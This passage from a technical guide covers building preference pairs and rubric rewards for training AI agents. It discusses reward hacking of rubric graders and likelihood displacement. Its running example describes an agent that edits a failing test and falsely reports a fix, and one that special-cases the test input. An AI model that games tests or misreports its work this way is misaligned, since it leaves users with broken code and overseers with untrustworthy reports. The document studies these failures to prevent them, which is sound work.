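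The problem arises because the comparisons can't determine a constant added to the value of every command. Adding 2 to each value changes nothing when both segments have three commands. But rerunning the same test, which wastes one command and so has an advantage of −1, would then earn +1 each time. Without discounting, the agent could earn more by rerunning the test forever than by finishing the repair. A constant that is too low makes the agent end the attempt early, whether or not it has done the work.

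In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned values, either as a reward or to pick the highest-valued action at each step. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched what they predicted from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Including segments that continue after an attempt has ended, with no further reward, brought the values closer to the right level but didn't fix them completely. Whether an agent stops or carries on can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant that no labeller chose.

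Partial return can lose information even when people judge by it. In an example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. On average, the risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. But people who always prefer the higher outcome rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their labels can't show whether the agent should take the risk. Labels based on regret would differ between the two cases, because they compare the decisions.

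Developers can also try to change how people make the comparison. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried showing people each segment's partial return or regret, training them to work it out themselves, and rewording the question. Showing the figures and training people both made choices fit the intended model more closely, but only training is practical, because showing the figures requires already knowing the true reward. Rewording the question helped in some settings but not others.

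People trained to judge by partial return followed that preference model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. When people were trained on one task and then labelled another, those taught partial return still applied it, but those taught regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group got tired from working out regret while learning a new task. A developer who wants labels based on the quality of decisions therefore needs to check how people judge the actual task, even after training them on a simpler one.

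## Building preference pairs from agent trajectories

Developers usually build preference pairs for agents from records of past attempts. The easiest way is to take a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and mark the successful one as chosen. But a failed attempt often contains many good steps, and training on such a pair can penalize most of them.

### Where to compare two attempts

Suppose two attempts at the date-parser task are identical for five steps. At step 6 one agent edits the parser and the other edits the test. Each then takes 14 more steps, such as running the other tests and reviewing its changes. DPO scores an attempt by adding up the log-probabilities of its steps, so the five shared steps cancel out. The later steps don't cancel, because the agents are now in different situations. Training lowers the probability of all 15 remaining steps of the failed attempt,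 including the sensible ones.

Methods that label each attempt separately lack even this protection. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that clicks a sort button. The click counts as wrong in an attempt where the purchase later fails, but as right in another where it succeeds. The conflict rate was 39% in one of the paper's two datasets and 27% in the other.

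One study merged matching page states from different attempts into a tree and used it to label individual actions. It tested the labels with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The success rate rose from 27.1% to 34.4% on 300 web tasks, and from 72.9% to 77.6% on 50 shopping tasks. The shopping gain is only about two tasks, so the larger set is better evidence that penalizing every action in a failed attempt does harm.

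The tree also supplies preference pairs. Where attempts diverge, the higher-scoring action becomes the chosen one. The score rewards actions that work and have a valid format, penalises loops, and gives extra weight to progress along the shortest known path. The pairs therefore teach the agent to prefer short routes as well as correct ones. For example, checking whether anyone needs a file before deleting it could score lower than deleting it at once.

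Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a simpler way to build per-step pairs. A program called a guardrail checks each step and marks the action as a pass or a fail. The developer groups actions that share a web address, a page fingerprint and a goal, then pairs each passing action in the group with each failing one. If the goal calls for high priority, the preferred action might set a form's priority field to "High" and the rejected action might set it to "Low". The pair doesn't include the rest of the failed attempt.

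Three passing and four failing actions on one page produce 12 pairs, so a page that agents visit often can dominate the data. The grouping also ignores what the agent did earlier. Clicking "submit" may be right the first time but wrong if the agent has already submitted the form and returned to an identical page.

Verma reports no results for this method, but cites *TGPO* for the claim that pairing whole trajectories lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. However, that figure is the gap between *TGPO*'s full method and ordinary DPO on the shopping tasks, and both used step-level labels. The KTO comparison is closer to what Verma wanted to show.

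### Pairing actions where attempts diverge

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, built preference pairs for a customer-service agent based on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent attempted tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks with a simulated customer. For each failed attempt, a program searched the successful attempts at the same task for a point where the agent acted differently. It then paired the two actions, with the one from the successful attempt as chosen and the one from the failed attempt as rejected.

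The program first looks for a moment in a successful attempt that involves the same entity, such as a booking, and the same pending goal. The facts known at the two moments must also overlap by at least 40%. If it finds none, it aligns the two attempts from the beginning and compares the sender and first 50 characters of each message until they differ.

State matching therefore finds situations that are similar but may not be identical. If the agents have five facts between them, two in common are enough for a match. The pair takes its history from the successful attempt, so the rejected action appears in a context where the agent never took it. Looking up a customer's fare class could be sensible in the failed attempt but pointless in a history where the agent already has that information.

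The point where two attempts diverge may also have nothing to do with the failure. One agent might look up the customer before the booking and another the reverse, and one might fail ten steps later for an unrelated reason. Tang filters out such cases using the benchmark's annotations of correct actions, dropping a pair if the successful attempt already contained an error or if the rejected action was correct. The filter removed 57% of candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. In the published algorithm, though, it applies only to pairs found by aligning messages, not to those found by matching states.

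After removing duplicates and allowing at most five pairs per task, Tang had 161 pairs. Many real tasks have no annotations to filter with. For these, a developer could restart the agent from the shared state, try each action several times and compare the success rates. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method, PROVER, which runs new continuations from states that a judge selects. Unlike state matching, PROVER can assign credit at states that don't recur across attempts.

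Tang tried 16 DPO training settings, varying the strength of the preference update, the learning rate and the number of steps. The agent used ToolGraph, a planner that adds guidance about tools to the prompt and helps select tool calls. ToolGraph alone raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and the best DPO setting raised it to 0.355. An earlier version was trained on pairs without ToolGraph's guidance in the prompt but run with it, and its reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The versions differed in other ways too, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop. Using the same prompt in the pairs as in deployment is still an easy precaution.

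The gain from DPO is modest evidence for the method. Tang picked the best of 16 settings on the same tasks that supplied the pairs, and reports no error bars. In airline and retail, where most of the gains occurred, DPO improved the result on 40 tasks and worsened it on 25. If DPO had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twelve. Telecom results changed little. About half of the telecom attempts used all 50 steps looking up information and never acted, and the pairs did not directly teach the model when to stop looking.

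### Changing only the relevant fault

Two actions at the same point can still differ in length, style and other ways, and the preference label doesn't identify which difference it was based on. One remedy is to make the chosen version by correcting the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this for ordinary chat answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote each answer, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo revised it while keeping most of the text.

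They compared these pairs with three other kinds, all built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the average overlap in wording between the two answers in a pair, and the largest gain in points on a benchmark of hard questions.

| How the pair was made | Overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best method for that data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model revises the model's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
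| Judge picks between two of the model's answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Judge picks between other models' answers | 18% | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| Stronger model writes a new answer, always chosen | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 |

A stronger model wrote every chosen answer in the top and bottom rows, but only the revisions produced a large gain. That gain required an anchored loss, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. On a later version of the benchmark, the revised pairs also did well with DPO (+5.05). Their best result there was only slightly higher than the best for judged pairs (+5.95 against +5.35). DPO lowered scores on both versions when the chosen answers were new ones from the stronger model. All these figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, so they are somewhat inflated.

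The revisions weren't strictly minimal either. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. In one example, it corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on that pair could learn to count better or to use more promotional language.

Revising an agent's attempt takes more care, because changing an action in the middle changes the tool results that follow. The developer has to either rerun the attempt from that point or compare only that action. A final report is easier to revise, since nothing comes after it.

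The parser task shows how to separate faults that whole attempts combine. Trajectory A, the real repair, differs from B, which edits the test, on three of the original five criteria. It differs from C, which recognises the test's input, on two. These pairs isolate one decision each:

| Shared history | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has found the fault in the parser | Repair the parser (from A) | Edit the test (from B) |
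| The agent has found the fault in the parser | Repair the parser (from A) | Add a special case for the test's text (from C) |
| The agent has edited the test | Report that the test changed and the parser is still broken | Report that the bug is fixed (from B) |
| The agent has added the special case | Report that only this exact text works | Report that the parser handles the format (from C) |

In the last two rows, the chosen report follows bad work. DPO doesn't reinforce that work, because it is in the shared history and cancels out. If the developer also trains the agent to imitate chosen attempts, the imitation should cover only the report, or it will teach the agent to edit tests. The repairs in the first two rows should vary in length, so that the longer code isn't always the chosen one.

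The rejected version should contain a mistake the agent actually makes. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) made 200 minimal pairs by replacing the tool's name in a call with a random wrong one and keeping the arguments. This isolates the choice of tool, but an agent that would never confuse those two tools learns little from the pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the model's own answers.

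### Covering both sides of a limit

Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from inventing tools and builds 100 pairs in which the needed tool is missing. The chosen response says the tool is missing, and the rejected one makes up a tool and its output. An agent that declines every request would satisfy all 100 pairs. If the developer adds 100 pairs in which the tool is available and the chosen response uses it, that agent would satisfy only half of the set. To satisfy both halves, an agent has to check which tools it has.

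Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, trained an agent on pairs of both kinds. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason about tools through reinforcement learning. That training had doubled its reward on tool tasks but made it much more likely to invent or misuse tools. The table shows how often it did so on requests it couldn't fulfil because it had either no tools or only an irrelevant one.

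| Version | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With an instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO on pairs of both kinds | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO undid about three-fifths of the increase in invented or misused tools, but it also lost about half of the added reward, even though the training data included pairs against needless refusal. Yin and colleagues didn't train a version without those pairs, so their results don't show how much worse the loss would have been. They call the trade-off unavoidable, but one DPO experiment on one model is too little evidence for that.

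Other limits also need companion pairs. A pair that prefers an honest stop (trajectory D) to a test edit needs a companion in which a repair is possible and the agent should make it. Pairs that discourage editing tests need companions in which the user asks the agent to correct a faulty test. Otherwise the agent may learn never to edit tests, even when the user asks it to.

### Letting a judge pick the winner

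When attempts are long, another model often decides which is better. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs from financial research tasks in which an agent looks up company data with many similar tools. Stronger models supplied reference attempts. The researchers trained Qwen models to imitate some of these, then had the trained models attempt other tasks. They compared each new attempt with the reference in a rubric-based evaluation and kept the pair only if the reference won.

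This filter is better than assuming that the stronger model always wins, because it removes cases where the reference is worse. The rejected attempts come from the model in training, so they contain its real mistakes. A judge can also be biased, for example towards whichever attempt it reads first. Showing it each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts guards against this order bias.

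The results depended on model size. The table compares the models before and after DPO, with answer quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Answer quality, imitation only | Answer quality, after DPO | Unfinished, imitation only | Unfinished, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.35 | 10.2% | 16.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.93 | 2.71 | 43.9% | 5.8% |

Cao and colleagues think the smaller model learned to make more tool calls but chose them less accurately, so it filled its context with useless data before reaching an answer. The larger model's drop in unfinished attempts is hard to dismiss, but the rise in answer quality is weaker evidence because the same evaluation method selected the pairs and measured answer quality.

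Discarding every pair the reference loses biases the model against approaches the reference didn't take, even where they work better. Suppose the model often takes a route the reference never took, and that route is better on 40 of 100 tasks and worse on the other 60. The filter keeps the 60 pairs in which the route loses and drops the 40 in which it wins. Unless the model can distinguish the two groups of tasks, it learns to avoid the route on all of them. The rubric adds to this bias, since two of its nine measures compare the agent's tools and number of steps with those of a reference attempt.

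Removing the disagreements also removes a brake on training. With all 100 pairs, and the labels reversed where the model's route won, DPO would settle at a finite margin between the two routes. The margin is the amount by which the chosen attempt's implied reward exceeds the rejected one's. According to *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels goes the other way, the margin before scaling by DPO's constant $\beta$ settles at

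$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 4, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ it has no limit. In the paper's experiment, the final margin was 1,041 with perfectly consistent labels and 114 when 5% of them were wrong. A developer who trusts the judge should therefore keep the pairs in which it prefers the model's attempt to the reference, and mark the attempt as chosen. If the judge's reliability is in doubt, a person can check a sample of these pairs first.

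### When the chosen attempt becomes less likely

A growing margin doesn't mean the agent is more likely to do what the chosen attempt did. DPO minimises

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen attempt, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains, only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so both probabilities can fall.

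Suppose an agent repairs the parser with probability 20% and edits the test with probability 20%. Training lowers these probabilities to 5% and 0.1%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −1.4 and −5.3, so the margin before scaling has grown from 0 to 3.9 and the loss has fallen. But the agent now repairs the parser a quarter as often, and the probability that it does something else has risen from 60% to about 95%.

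Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but the probability can also move to responses with the opposite meaning. When they trained a small model to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell on average from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of the two words, and that difference leaves out much of the negative meaning they share.

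The same thing happened when models were trained to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. The refusal rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make it refuse. An agent developer might create a similar problem by pairing two honest reports of failure because one is slightly clearer. Training could then shift some probability from honest reports to false ones.

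Razin and colleagues developed a score to find risky pairs before training. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

and a higher value means the model represents the responses more similarly. In their main tests, ranking groups of pairs by this score exactly matched how far the chosen responses' probabilities fell. The number of characters that differed did not predict the fall. A minimal revision is therefore not dangerous merely because it changes few words, but the developer should check how similar the two versions look to the model. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that imitates the chosen response also prevented the drop, but helped less.

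Other remedies change the loss. The anchored loss that worked well on revised answers directly raises the chosen answer's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reduced the fall in this probability with a different formula, though its theoretical condition for preventing the fall is necessary but not proved sufficient. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each action a finite target, so training stops at that target instead of widening the margin indefinitely.

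Making the chosen attempt less likely may be an improvement if the agent already does better than that attempt. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on answers from mostly weaker models, they got their best results with a loss that deliberately lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers.

To detect the problem, a developer can record the chosen reward, which is the first logarithm in the loss, separately from the margin. Some software multiplies it by $\beta$, which doesn't change its sign. Tang's training runs show why the margin alone is a poor guide:

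| Training setting | Chosen reward | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Airline, retail and banking improved |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking reward fell to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

The worst of these runs had the largest margin and ranked the most pairs correctly. Its negative chosen reward was the warning.

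Whether the chosen reward is rising or falling matters as well as its sign. In a training run on a vision-language model in *ACPO* (2026), the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined steadily, but it was still about +2 at the end, so a check for negative values would have missed the decline. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses also became less likely on test data, so the developer should track held-out pairs too. Sampling new actions at the point where a pair diverges can then show what the agent does instead of the chosen action.

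A model can lose other abilities even when the chosen reward stays steady. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the tool-name pairs and 447 pairs about writing style, with an added term for imitating the chosen answers. The chosen reward stayed almost flat, and more than 96% of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Accuracy still fell by 30 points on sorting requests into five categories, a task that no pair covered. It hardly changed on another uncovered task, extracting details from financial filings, so the pairs alone weren't a reliable guide to which abilities would suffer.

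Yuan's first scoring method would also have given a false alarm. Partway through training, it measured average accuracy on the extraction task at 62%, because it counted "1" as wrong when the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting either form raised the figure to 99%.

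## Rubrics that score several criteria at once

A rubric states in advance the reasons for preferring one output over another, which a model would otherwise have to infer from preference pairs. A rubric can still fail if the grader misjudges a criterion, if it omits something important, or if the scoring formula lets success on easy criteria offset failure on a critical one.

### From a checklist to a reward

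Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. For each question, the model read a reference answer and listed an average of seven or eight criteria that a grader could judge one at a time. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. In the rubric, applying the formula and recommending the smaller dose are essential criteria, and explaining why the dose is smaller is an important one.

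The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the list is. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole list and gives one score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights but makes it harder to see where a score came from.

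They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, and implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. The comparison was with training on a grader's overall score without a rubric. Relative to that, scores rose by up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Part of the gain came from the reference answers, as a second experiment on HealthBench shows:

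| What the grader used in training | Score on 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| No rubric, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing a rubric for each question worked better than using a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", because the generic list missed requirements and mistakes specific to each question. In another comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels instead raised it to 38.8% and removing the pitfalls made no difference. In these tests, the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights.

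Rubrics written by models can contain odd criteria. The reference answer to one chemistry question is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric for that question has seven criteria, including one for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word comes from the question and is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". With the weights above, the reference answer scores only 0.36. An answer could also lose marks for questioning the word instead of explaining it.

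### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model with two different graders, GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of stronger models that had no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76–83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

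Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Wrongly credited before training | Newly credited but rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
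| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last column starts high partly because a grader's random errors also appear as new credit. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is more worrying because it means a growing share of what the model learned was how to trigger errors. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving.

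The graders made three kinds of error, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should help with the first kind but not the other two.

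In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two graders kept the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. In one example, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the grader accepted an answer that only remarked that guidelines differ between regions.

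Few developers can afford to keep a panel of three leading models as a permanent check. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs only the model being trained. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap was smallest at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The training grader's scores didn't work as a warning sign because they kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

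### Winning by the rubric and losing without it

Even a perfect grader can't judge a factor that the rubric leaves out. After training the medical model with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

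On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what each one checks and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% for avoiding something or being verifiably correct. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance and correctness criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

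We would expect this pattern when training optimises some factors and omits others. Such a list is understandable, since a writer can name the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. The evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't retrain the model on a rebalanced list.

Criteria of the neglected kind can be easier to check for agents. A program can check that "the agent left the tests unchanged" by comparing files, whereas checking that a medical answer contains no false claim takes expert knowledge.

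### Easy criteria that outweigh a critical one

A rubric can list every relevant factor and still reward the wrong attempt. Suppose the rubric for the parser task gives a weight of 5 each to "other dates parse", "tests untouched" and "report true", and 3 each to "test passes" and "existing behaviour kept". Trajectory B, which edits the test and reports a fix, satisfies only the last two and scores 6/21, or 0.29. Trajectory D, which stops and honestly says so, scores 13/21, or 0.62.

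The designer then adds six minor criteria worth 2 each, such as listing the changed lines and describing the original error. B's report can satisfy all six, which raises B's score to 18/33, or 0.55. If D's one-line report satisfies none, D's score falls to 0.39. Each minor criterion is worth less than half as much as leaving the tests alone, but together they put B, the dishonest attempt, ahead of D.

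*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of compensation in medical advice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a weighted sum of criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by doctors, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

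The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

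$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and the product is 1 only if every $c_i$ in the group is 1. Suppose a group has four criteria and the model meets each half the time, independently. Raising the chance of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points raises the chance of earning the group's credit by only 1.25 points. If the model already meets each of the other three 90% of the time, the same improvement raises it by 7.3 points. Improving on one easy criterion therefore adds little reward unless the model usually meets the others. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels its credit whatever else the answer contains.

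| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups, failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the formula was part of the cause. The remaining loss is large enough that omitted criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues gave as the cause of a similar reversal, could also have contributed. Strict grouping isn't essential, because implicit aggregation did just as well in medicine. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness. Grouping the unchanged criteria, giving them one overall score, and rewriting them one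 at a time each recovered at most 3.2 points, so neither grouping nor rewriting was enough alone.

No version trained on a rubric scored as high on appropriateness as the untrained model. Training the model to imitate the example answers supplied with the training data did better, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness, but lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests. The grouping happens once, before training, and adds no computation when people use the model. The researchers didn't measure how much computation it adds to grading.

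The grouping of criteria determines whether an agent gets any reward for failing honestly. If the eleven parser criteria form one group for the work and one for the report, B and D both score 0, D because the test still fails and its report is too short. The designer could instead put "existing behaviour kept", "tests untouched" and "report true" in one group and everything else in another, so that D scores 0.39 and B and C score 0. A high score in one group can still compensate for a low score in another, so a group made up only of easy criteria would bring the problem back.

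### Hiding some criteria at each step

A model can easily learn a shortcut for a criterion that is rewarded at every training step. For example, it can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt by opening with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by hiding a random part of each rubric at every step and scoring each attempt by the weighted share of the remaining criteria it meets. All the attempts in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

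They trained Qwen models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
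| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In medicine, a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout. But recognising the peak requires a second, reliable grader, and the stronger grader cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, whereas dropout needs no extra grading. Even with half the criteria hidden, the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none.

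Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, at least one of them still rewards the shortcut three times out of four. Hiding similar criteria together improved the results further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

Hiding criteria at random could be risky when training an agent. If the five original parser criteria have equal weights and training hides two at random, one draw in ten hides both "tests untouched" and "report true". In that step B scores 0.67 and D scores 0.33, so training favours the test edit. A designer could avoid this by never hiding the critical criteria.

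### Attacking a rubric before training

Hiding criteria does not fix a rubric that is missing one. For example, a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" that checks only the city's name gives full marks to an answer that says Paris is in Asia. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for such gaps before training begins.

A language model acts as the attacker and writes an answer that meets every criterion but substantially fails the task. A second call to the model judges, without seeing the rubric, whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a third call revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if it lowers the flawed answer's score and a reviewer finds that it keeps the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

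On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly by the model scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time. After the attacks and repairs, this rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible weaknesses without writing an answer that exploited them, so repairs worked much better when they were based on an actual flawed answer. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

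Models trained with the repaired rubrics also performed better, with the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training with the repaired ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%, so the repairs added much less.

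The main drawback is that every rubric needs several rounds of model calls, though only once. The same model also carries out the attacks, judges the faults and makes the repairs, so a mistake it can't detect may survive every round.

In the parser task, an attack on the rubric "test passes" might produce trajectory B, and the repair would add "tests untouched". The next attack might produce C, and the repair would add "other dates parse". But the attacker would have to carry out each attempt in the environment, because the tool results have to be real, and that takes more work than writing a flawed answer.

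### Revising criteria as the policy learns

MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, uses what the policy has already done, whereas an attacker has to guess what the policy will do. It first makes credit harder to earn by having the grader score each criterion three ways: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. For instance, an answer that states the wrong sample size contains the required kind of information but still fails.

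After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, but never so much that an optional criterion outranks a mandatory one. It also rewrites unclear criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite takes effect only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

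The table gives accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Best of three other algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

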